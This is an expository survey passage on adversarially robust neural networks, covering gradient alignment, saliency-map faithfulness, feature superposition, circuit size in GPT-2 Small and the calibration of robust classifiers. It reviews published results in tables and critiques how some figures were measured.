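The measure is only a proxy for human judgement. LPIPS was built to compare images rather than gradients, and the score of the data distribution also covers parts of a picture that are irrelevant to its label, which an ideal classifier would ignore. Srinivas and colleagues tested whether networks ignore such parts by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.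 They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If gradient direction and robustness are as closely linked as this account implies, training a network to have aligned gradients might also make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this without any attacks during training. For each image x and each class t, they chose a target gradient g(x, t) and minimized

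ordinary loss + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))],

where fₜ is the network's output for class t. The cosine is 1 when the network's gradient points in the same direction as the target.

The simplest targets point from the image towards the average training image of class t, or towards a single example of that class. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(t | x) equals the score given class t minus the score without any class information, and a diffusion model can estimate both. Ganz and colleagues tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

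| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (0.5) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, class-average targets | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
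| Vision transformer, class-average targets | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, ℓ2 adversarial training | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

In the ResNet experiments, even a crude target, the direction of an average image, raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from zero to 47%. Giving the alignment term more weight made the gradients more aligned and the networks more robust. When Ganz and colleagues added the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78%.

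Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) warned in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that a penalty meant to improve alignment might work by shrinking the gradients, which is already known to increase robustness. This is less of a concern here because the cosine doesn't depend on a gradient's length, though the gradients could still have become shorter during training. Diffusion targets also give the network information that it doesn't get from ordinary or adversarial training. On the transformer, they raised clean accuracy by five points as well, while class-average targets gave little robustness, so some of the diffusion targets' advantage may come from this extra information.

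*Counterfactual Training* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its method trains networks so that the changes needed to alter a prediction are plausible. This made the networks much more robust to FGSM and PGD, although robustness wasn't the main goal.

### Does a readable map show what the network uses?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a saliency map as faithful if it highlights all the regions that substantially affect the output and no others. People can't tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, but a misleading map that outlined the boat would look more accurate.

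Etmann and colleagues give a simple geometric reason why a gradient map can look like the image. They define the alignment between an image x and its gradient g as |x · g| / ‖g‖, which is large when the two point in similar directions. For a linear classifier with score x · z, the gradient is z, so the alignment is |x · z| / ‖z‖. This is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the classifier's robustness at x. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with gradient penalties of different strengths, and the median alignment rose with the median robustness. But within a single network, they saw no correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment.

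They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In pictures of white digits on black, the black pixels have a value of zero and add nothing to x · g. But an empty area can matter, since the absence of left-hand strokes helps distinguish a 3 from an 8. Correctly highlighting that area would lower a map's alignment score.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a more direct test called DiffROAR. They rank each image's pixels by gradient size, then make one dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels and another that keeps only the same share of bottom-ranked pixels, for example 10%. They train a new network on each dataset. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so it is positive if the pixels with large gradients are more informative and averages zero for a random ranking.

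For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels that the gradients ranked lowest than from those they ranked highest. For robust ResNets it was positive, and larger training budgets increased it. But a small, fully connected standard network trained on photos of house numbers also had positive values, though lower ones than its robust counterparts.

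DiffROAR measures which pixels are informative to a newly trained network, which may use different cues from the original. So Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they knew what the networks used. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

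They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. A simpler task helps explain the difference. Each input is ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but the gradient of the sum is the same at all five positions, wherever the informative one is. The sum is also fragile, because an attacker who can lower every number by 0.35 can reduce it from 1 to −0.75 for a positive example. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 still detects the 0.65 that remains at the informative position, and its gradient is zero at the positions it ignores. Shah and colleagues trained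 networks on this task and found that the standard network's gradient was equal at the five positions, while the gradient of a network robust to changes of 0.35 had a clear peak at the informative one.

BlockMNIST is the best evidence that robust training can make gradients more faithful, because the right answer is known. The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared matched pairs of standard and robust ImageNet networks in five architectures, using nine ways to make saliency maps. One test, for example, was whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Robust networks did better with the three gradient-based methods but not with the others, including methods that find important regions by masking parts of the image. If robust training had made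 networks rely much more on the object, the masking methods should have detected this too. The improvement may therefore come mostly from less noisy gradients.

Nourelahi and colleagues also ran two tests that don't assume the network uses the object. Deletion blanks out the pixels a map rates most important first and tracks the network's confidence in the class, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, so the confidence should rise quickly. Robust networks scored better on deletion and standard networks scored better on insertion, whichever kind of method made the maps. This is probably because robust networks are less confident to begin with. Average confidence was 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Even if both fell by the same proportion at every step, the area under the robust network's deletion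 curve would be 37% smaller, which counts as a better result. These tests can compare two maps for the same network, but they are a poor way to compare a robust network with a standard one.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured both faithfulness and people's opinions. It tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast accuracy falls, while trying to keep the altered images close to natural ones. The table gives the results for standard and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

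| ROAD faithfulness (higher is better) | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, standard | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradients, robust | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, standard | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, robust | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Robust training barely changed how faithfully plain gradients showed what the networks used, but it made people trust the classifications more. 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient maps for the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without knowing which network each came from. On a five-point scale, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the standard networks and 3.08 for the robust ones. Their rating of whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 to 2.99. The robust networks were less accurate on clean images, at 80.5% against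 90.9% on CIFAR-10, so better predictions didn't justify the extra trust either.

Other changes to a network can also improve these maps. When Bhusal and colleagues added a blurring filter inside the adversarially trained ImageNette network, the faithfulness of its plain gradients rose from 0.13 to 0.19, while robust accuracy hardly changed (12.2% to 13.5%). *Smaller is Better* (2025) used ROAD on traffic-sign classifiers and found that most methods of pruning a network (removing some of its connections) gave more faithful plain gradients than standard or adversarial training.

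Most of this work concerns images, where people can recognise the patterns that a robust network responds to. Other kinds of data may have no such patterns, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

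## Are the internal features of robust networks easier to interpret?

Readable gradients show which pixels matter to a network. To find out what the network computes from those pixels, researchers look at its internal units. In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, the last layer before the class scores outputs 2,048 numbers, called the representation of the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. If each number corresponded to something recognisable, such as stripes or fur, people could work out from the weights why the network chose a label.

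### Inverting and visualizing representations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed how badly a standard network's representation can match what people see. They took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and searched for a change δ to the first that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R(x) is the representation of image x. With a standard ResNet-50, the result still looked like the first photograph but had nearly the same representation as the second.

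They repeated the search with networks given ℓ2 adversarial training on ImageNet, or on a version of it with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". This time the altered image came to look like the second photograph, whichever photograph the search started from. The procedure, called representation inversion, also worked for objects from classes not in the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited the Euclidean length of δ and measured how close the two representations could get. A small change to the image could make a standard network's representation nearly match the target, but a robust network required a change much larger than the maximum used in training. Robust training alone doesn't guarantee that the representations will stay apart under changes larger than that maximum.

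Their other experiment was feature visualization, which follows the gradient with respect to the pixels to find an image that makes one number in the representation as large as possible. For standard networks, the result often resembles the starting image or an abstract pattern. Earlier researchers got better pictures by shifting and rotating the image during the search, or by allowing only natural-looking images, but then it's hard to know how much of the picture comes from the network. For robust networks, increasing a given number produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images without these methods, and the test photographs that activated that number most contained the concept too. Starting from a photo and stopping the search early added the concept, such as stripes, to that photo.

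Apart from one distance measurement, this evidence consists of pictures that readers have to judge for themselves. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) measured how natural such pictures look, using matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust network's generated images were closer to natural images, at a distance of 88.25 compared with 152.29 for the standard network. But a natural-looking picture doesn't necessarily help people understand what a unit does. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed in 2020 that claims about robust models' closeness to human vision rested mostly on visualizations, and called for large experiments with people.

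### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran such an experiment on nine ImageNet models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They picked 84 units at random from each model. In each trial, a crowd worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

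When the example images were synthetic feature visualizations, people did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one. They also did better with it than with every other model except GoogLeNet. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% for all nine models, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

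Synthetic images depend on a unit's gradient, which robust training could make more readable without changing what the unit responds to. The robust network had no clear advantage with photographs, which don't depend on the gradient. Robust training may therefore improve the synthetic images without making the units easier to understand. This isn't certain, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers, while Engstrom and colleagues visualized only the last layer before the class scores. Zimmermann and colleagues also designed their study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller gain.

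The task was also easy, because the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50, people's accuracy fell sharply. They didn't run this harder version on the robust network, so people may understand its units better or worse over their full range of activation.

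Language models can now replace human raters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from the inputs that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the feature's activity. Comparing robust and standard networks this way would be fairly cheap. But most recent work on the internals of robust networks measures how many features they store and how much those features overlap.

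### How overlapping features help an attacker

A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a direction in activation space and the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes single units hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated features.

For example, a layer with two units can store three features as three arrows of length 1, pointing 120° apart. To read off how strongly a feature is present, the network takes the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, so if only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which makes all three readouts correct. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel out and every readout is zero.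 Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one input.

The effect of one feature on another's readout is called interference. An attacker who wants to hide the first feature can add the other two at strength 0.5 each, which lowers the first readout from 1 to 0.5. The readouts for the added features are −0.25, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network doesn't detect them.

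With more features, many small interferences can add up. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.2 or −0.2. To shift the readout of one target feature, an attacker can change each of the other 99 by 0.05, choosing up or down so that all the effects add. The total shift is 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, while the Euclidean length of the change is only about 0.5. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would shift its readout by 0.5. On ordinary inputs, few features are present and their effects partly cancel, so the network can usually tolerate the interference.

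Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether real attacks work this way. They trained small linear networks to find which of several classes had the most evidence, with the input passing through a layer that had fewer dimensions than classes. The directions PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best directions calculated from the overlaps. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, each class had its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried.

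Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the ten classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, for example, create vulnerability without it.

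### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If attackers exploit overlaps, adversarial training might reduce them, which could also make single units easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature the model has learned has a weight vector of length about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension. Any value above 1 means superposition. Gorton and Lewis controlled this number by changing how sparse the features were in the training data. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

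Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on a mix of clean and attacked inputs, with an ℓ2 attack budget of 10% of the input's length. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one.

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so the same count isn't possible there. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. They trained them on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that had been trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions and could use 8, 16 or 32 of them at once. When the autoencoders used the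 same number of directions, reconstruction error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

Lower reconstruction error shows that the activations are easier to compress, and less superposition is only one possible reason. Gorton and Lewis argue that more superposition should make reconstruction harder, because the autoencoder has more features to learn and more of them are active at once. They could think of no other change to the network that would lower the error. But an autoencoder can also reconstruct a layer's activations easily if they vary along only a few directions, whether or not features overlap. In the extreme case, a layer with the same activations for every image would have no reconstruction error and would contain no information about the images. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations, but this does not rule out the alternative, because it removes differences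 in overall scale and leaves correlations between units.

Another of their results fits the interference account more directly. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 dictionary features, while images altered by PGD activated 351. One-step FGSM attacks, however, raised the average only to 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

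F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, F is only 1.18. Dividing F by the number of units gives ψ, a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units. In toy models where the true amount of superposition was known, ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

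They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18s with several perturbation budgets. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's size:

| Task and network | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes (digits or clothing) | Increase, up to twice the standard network's number |
| Ten classes (digits or clothing) | Decrease of up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
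| Very narrow networks (8 units or filters), digits | Decrease at every level of difficulty |
| Wide networks (512 units or 64 filters), digits | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, early layers | Decrease of up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, late layers | Increase, up to four times the standard network's number |

When Bereska and colleagues cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in its late layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

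This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only improvements. Their ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, a much harder task for a network of that size than distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The two studies also measured different things, so their results could conflict even for the same network.

Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features depends on the size of the dictionary and on how well the autoencoder has learned, so it's mainly useful for comparing networks under identical settings. The increases are also relative to the standard network, so a rise in ψ from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, would double the number of effective features without creating superposition by their definition. Some results also don't fit their explanation. In three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training raised the number of features, while stronger training reduced it below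 the standard network's.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that when robustness reduces superposition, it does so because robust models drop their non-robust features and have fewer left to store. Elimadi used the same toy models as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, treating the small ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the standard model kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

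The match is perfect, but it was almost inevitable given the data. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 or more, while a small feature is never larger than 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase any small feature or make it appear from nothing, so a model trained against this attack would benefit little from storing it. These toy models also don't classify images, a task that real non-robust features can help with. And the explanation can't be general if Bereska and colleagues are right that some networks gain features as they become robust.

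### Are the computations simpler too?

Even if a network stores fewer features, the way it combines them may be just as complicated. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi started from the published weights and trained several copies on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had ordinary training, and the others also trained on small worst-case changes to the vectors that represent the words. A ten-step attack raised the loss by 1.642 in the standard model and by 0.362 in the most robust one.

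The main test was indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". Both models preferred the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference in ability can't explain much of the difference in their internals. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. At the important positions in the sentences, 1,196 dictionary features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one.

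To measure the computation itself, Elimadi looked for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour on its own. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 other processing blocks, with 32,491 connections between them. Elimadi ranked the connections by their estimated importance, kept the top k, and gave all the others the signals from a sentence with the two names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that it restores:

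F(k) = (score with k connections − score with none) / (score with all − score with none).

The score measures how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one. The table gives the smallest circuit, of the sizes Elimadi tried, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
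| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A circuit needs about half of the standard model's connections to reproduce 95% of the behaviour, but only 6% of the robust model's. The robust model has no advantage when the circuit has to reproduce only 85% or less. Robust training would therefore leave far fewer connections to study for someone who needed a nearly complete account of how the model does the task, but not for someone who wanted a rough one.

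The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models, which had weaker adversarial training, and in a pair of models trained on a different collection of text. Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, so models that tie in the table may still differ slightly, but the gap at 95% is too large for that to matter. This evidence is limited mainly because it all comes from one behaviour in one small language model.

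The experiment also shows why reconstruction error is a poor measure of superposition. As the models became more robust, more of the variation in their activations fell along a few directions. Elimadi treats this as separate evidence of simpler representations, since measuring it doesn't require an autoencoder. But this concentration would also make the activations easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped as much as before.

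### Simpler or poorer?

A network can be easier to analyse because it does less. In Elimadi's second task, Greater-Than, the model must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. The robust model had 36% fewer active features on this task, but its score also fell from 0.671 to 0.442, so Elimadi doesn't treat the lower count as independent evidence of a simpler mechanism. The result for indirect object identification is more convincing because the model kept its ability on that task, though a model could get simpler on one task by losing its ability on others.

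Something similar may happen in image classifiers. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that robust networks have "simpler and more generic features" than standard ones. Simple features may be easier to describe, but they could miss details that separate similar classes, such as ImageNet's more than 100 classes of dog. However, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the features a robust network drops are mostly shortcuts.

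Representation inversion can roughly recover an image from a robust network's representation, but standard networks may keep much of the same information about the image. Earlier researchers had also recovered recognisable images from standard networks by restricting the search to natural-looking pictures. The difference is that a standard network's representation also matches many strange images, and an unrestricted search tends to find one of those first.

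The wide networks that Bereska and colleagues trained gained features as they became robust, so if their units are easier to interpret, having fewer features can't be the reason. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such networks may replace shortcuts with richer features that are closer to the ones people use, or that only networks that lose features become more interpretable. We can't tell from their measure which is right, because it counts features without testing whether anyone can understand them.

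## Is a robust network's confidence more trustworthy?

A hospital might accept a network's diagnosis when the confidence is above 95% and send all other cases to a doctor. This is safe only if the network is rarely wrong when it is that confident. Standard networks tend to be too confident, especially about their mistakes. Robust networks are less confident, but on ordinary images most of them are right much more often than their confidence suggests.

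### Measuring calibration

A classifier computes a score sₖ for each class k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A network is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. ICLR Blogposts compares this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them.

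The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |average confidence − accuracy|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
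|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 92% | 6 points | 3 points |

The ECE is 5%. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin, where its accuracy exceeds its confidence, and overconfident in the highest. Over all 1,000 predictions, its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 84%, so comparing only the averages would hide most of the miscalibration. The ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because it ignores the sign of each gap. A network can also have a low ECE without being useful. If it guessed at random among ten equally common classes, always with 10% confidence, its ECE would be about zero.

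Miscalibration is often easy to reduce with temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by the same number T before the softmax. A T below 1 raises the network's confidence, and a T above 1 lowers it. For example, if a two-class network's scores differ by 1, its confidence is 73%. A T of 0.5 raises this to 88%, and a T of 2 lowers it to 62%. Researchers pick the T that gives the best calibration on a set of labelled images. The rescaling doesn't change the network's labels or its robust accuracy. Since this correction is so easy, better calibration is an important benefit of robust training only if the robust network is still better calibrated than the standard one after temperature scaling is applied to both.

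### Two analyses of RobustBench models

Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of RobustBench's ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks on clean images. The robust networks had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, since their best T was below 1. The only overconfident networks were the standard one and one trained to keep images as far as possible from the decision boundary.

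The highest ECE was 70%, for a network that used hypersphere embedding. This design normalizes the network's features and last-layer weights, which limits how far apart the class scores can be. A standard network with the same design also had unusually low confidence, so robust training is probably not the main cause of the high ECE. The pool had about 39 networks, so leaving this one out would lower the average ECE only from 21% to about 20%.

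Temperature scaling brought the robust networks' ECE down to a few per cent, but they were still less well calibrated than the standard network. The ℓ2-robust networks did better, and some were better calibrated than the standard network without any scaling, though this advantage disappeared once Croce and colleagues scaled both.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, got a very different result with many of the same networks. They paired each of 71 ℓ∞-robust networks from RobustBench, 49 of them for CIFAR-10, with a standard network of the same architecture.

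| Average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images | Robust networks | Standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 21% | 4% (one network) |
| Grabinski and colleagues | 19% | 67% |

The figures for robust networks agree, but those for standard networks are far apart, and 67% is very unlikely to be an ordinary ECE. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the network's error rate. The 49 standard CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues list have an average accuracy of 92%, which would limit their average ECE to about 8%. For the standard network in RobustBench, the limit is 5.2%, and Croce and colleagues measured an ECE of 4%.

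An ECE above the error rate requires underconfidence. To have an ECE of 67% with 92% accuracy, the standard networks' average confidence would have to be about 40% or lower. But Grabinski and colleagues report that these networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. The standard networks' average ECE was also almost the same under PGD attack (68%) as on clean images, even though their accuracy fell below 20%.

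One possible explanation for the 67% is the formula Grabinski and colleagues give for the ECE, which has an adjustable exponent p. They raise each gap to the power p, take the average, and then take the p-th root. The ordinary ECE has p = 1. Larger values give more weight to the largest gaps, and at p = ∞ only the largest gap counts. They don't state which p they used. For overconfident networks with 92% accuracy, p = 2 would raise the highest possible ECE from 8% to 28%, and only a p of about 7 or more would allow 67%. They might also have computed something else, such as the average confidence on wrong answers. The workshop and conference versions of the paper both report 67% without explaining the calculation.

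If Grabinski and colleagues used the same unusual calculation for the robust networks, the close match between 19% and 21% is a coincidence. Their CIFAR-100 results also show almost no difference between robust and standard networks (30% and 31%), though they warn that the ECE is less reliable on this 100-class dataset because accuracy is lower.

The pairs are not fully matched either. Some robust networks had extra training data, but none of the standard ones did. In 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network was more accurate even on clean images. This is unusual for robust training and suggests that some standard networks were poorly trained. Croce and colleagues' analysis is therefore the better evidence on calibration, although it includes only one standard network.

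### Less overconfident, or better calibrated?

The title of Grabinski and colleagues' paper refers to a different measure, overconfidence, which doesn't depend on how they calculated the ECE. They define overconfidence as a network's average confidence when it is wrong, and underconfidence as 100% minus its average confidence when it is right. Robust networks were consistently less overconfident on both clean and attacked images.

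A network can be less overconfident in this sense and still be much worse calibrated. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of images correctly. One always has 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its overconfidence is 90% because it is just as confident when it is wrong. The other always has 30% confidence. Its overconfidence is only 30%, but its ECE is 60%. The two measures are connected by this equation:

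overconfidence · error rate − underconfidence · accuracy = average confidence − accuracy.

For the network with 30% confidence, this is 0.3 · 0.1 − 0.7 · 0.9 = −0.6. Lowering an accurate network's confidence on every input does more harm on its many correct predictions than good on its few wrong ones.

Grabinski and colleagues concluded in their workshop paper that adversarial training gives better-calibrated networks. They qualified this in the later conference version, writing that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, but are consistently less overconfident.

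For the hospital, it may matter more whether the network is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. If it is, the hospital can choose a threshold that sends most of the mistakes to a doctor, even if the confidence values themselves are too low. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random confidence gives 0.5. Grabinski and colleagues report these values for CIFAR-10:

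| Network | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust, different pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust, different activation | 0.897 | 0.976 |

On clean images, robust and standard networks' confidence predicted their mistakes about equally well across all the CIFAR-10 pairs, while on ImageNet the standard network's confidence predicted them best. So robust training doesn't seem to help users find a network's mistakes on such images.

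Under PGD, the standard networks were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confidence threshold would have kept the errors and rejected the correct answers. The robust networks' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but most of the robust networks had trained on PGD or similar attacks. Grabinski and colleagues also used confidence to detect images altered by Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and the standard networks' confidence worked almost as well as the robust networks'. They suspect that robust networks have overfitted to the attacks used in training.

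They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with common kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. Robust networks were less overconfident on these images, and their confidence was generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was worse at this for changes that affect an image's colours, namely fog, brightness, contrast and saturation.

The table also shows that architecture matters. Image classifiers shrink their internal feature maps as they process a picture, and the ordinary ways of shrinking them can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. The robust network with different pooling removes the fine detail first, and its confidence on clean images was almost as informative as the standard network's. It was also confident when right and much less so when wrong, whereas the ordinary robust PreActResNet-18's confidence varied widely. Grabinski and colleagues found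 the same pattern in ten training runs with different random starts. A robust network with a learnable activation function instead of the usual ReLU showed a similar improvement, but it was the only one of its kind on the leaderboard. The robust networks in each comparison also differed in training method, so the improvements may not come entirely from the pooling or the activation function.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

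Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give a mathematical reason for the underconfidence. They consider two classes, A and B, and an input x that belongs to A with probability z. The network gives A the probability α. In ordinary training, the expected loss is

−z · ln α − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α),

which is lowest when α = z. With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore favours a perfectly calibrated network.

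Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The expected loss becomes

−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

If z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the best α is 0.77, so the network is right 95% of the time with only 77% confidence. Class B then has a probability of 0.23, which the attacker can lower to 0.03. If α were 0.80, the attacker could lower it to zero, and the loss would be infinite on the 5% of cases that belong to B.

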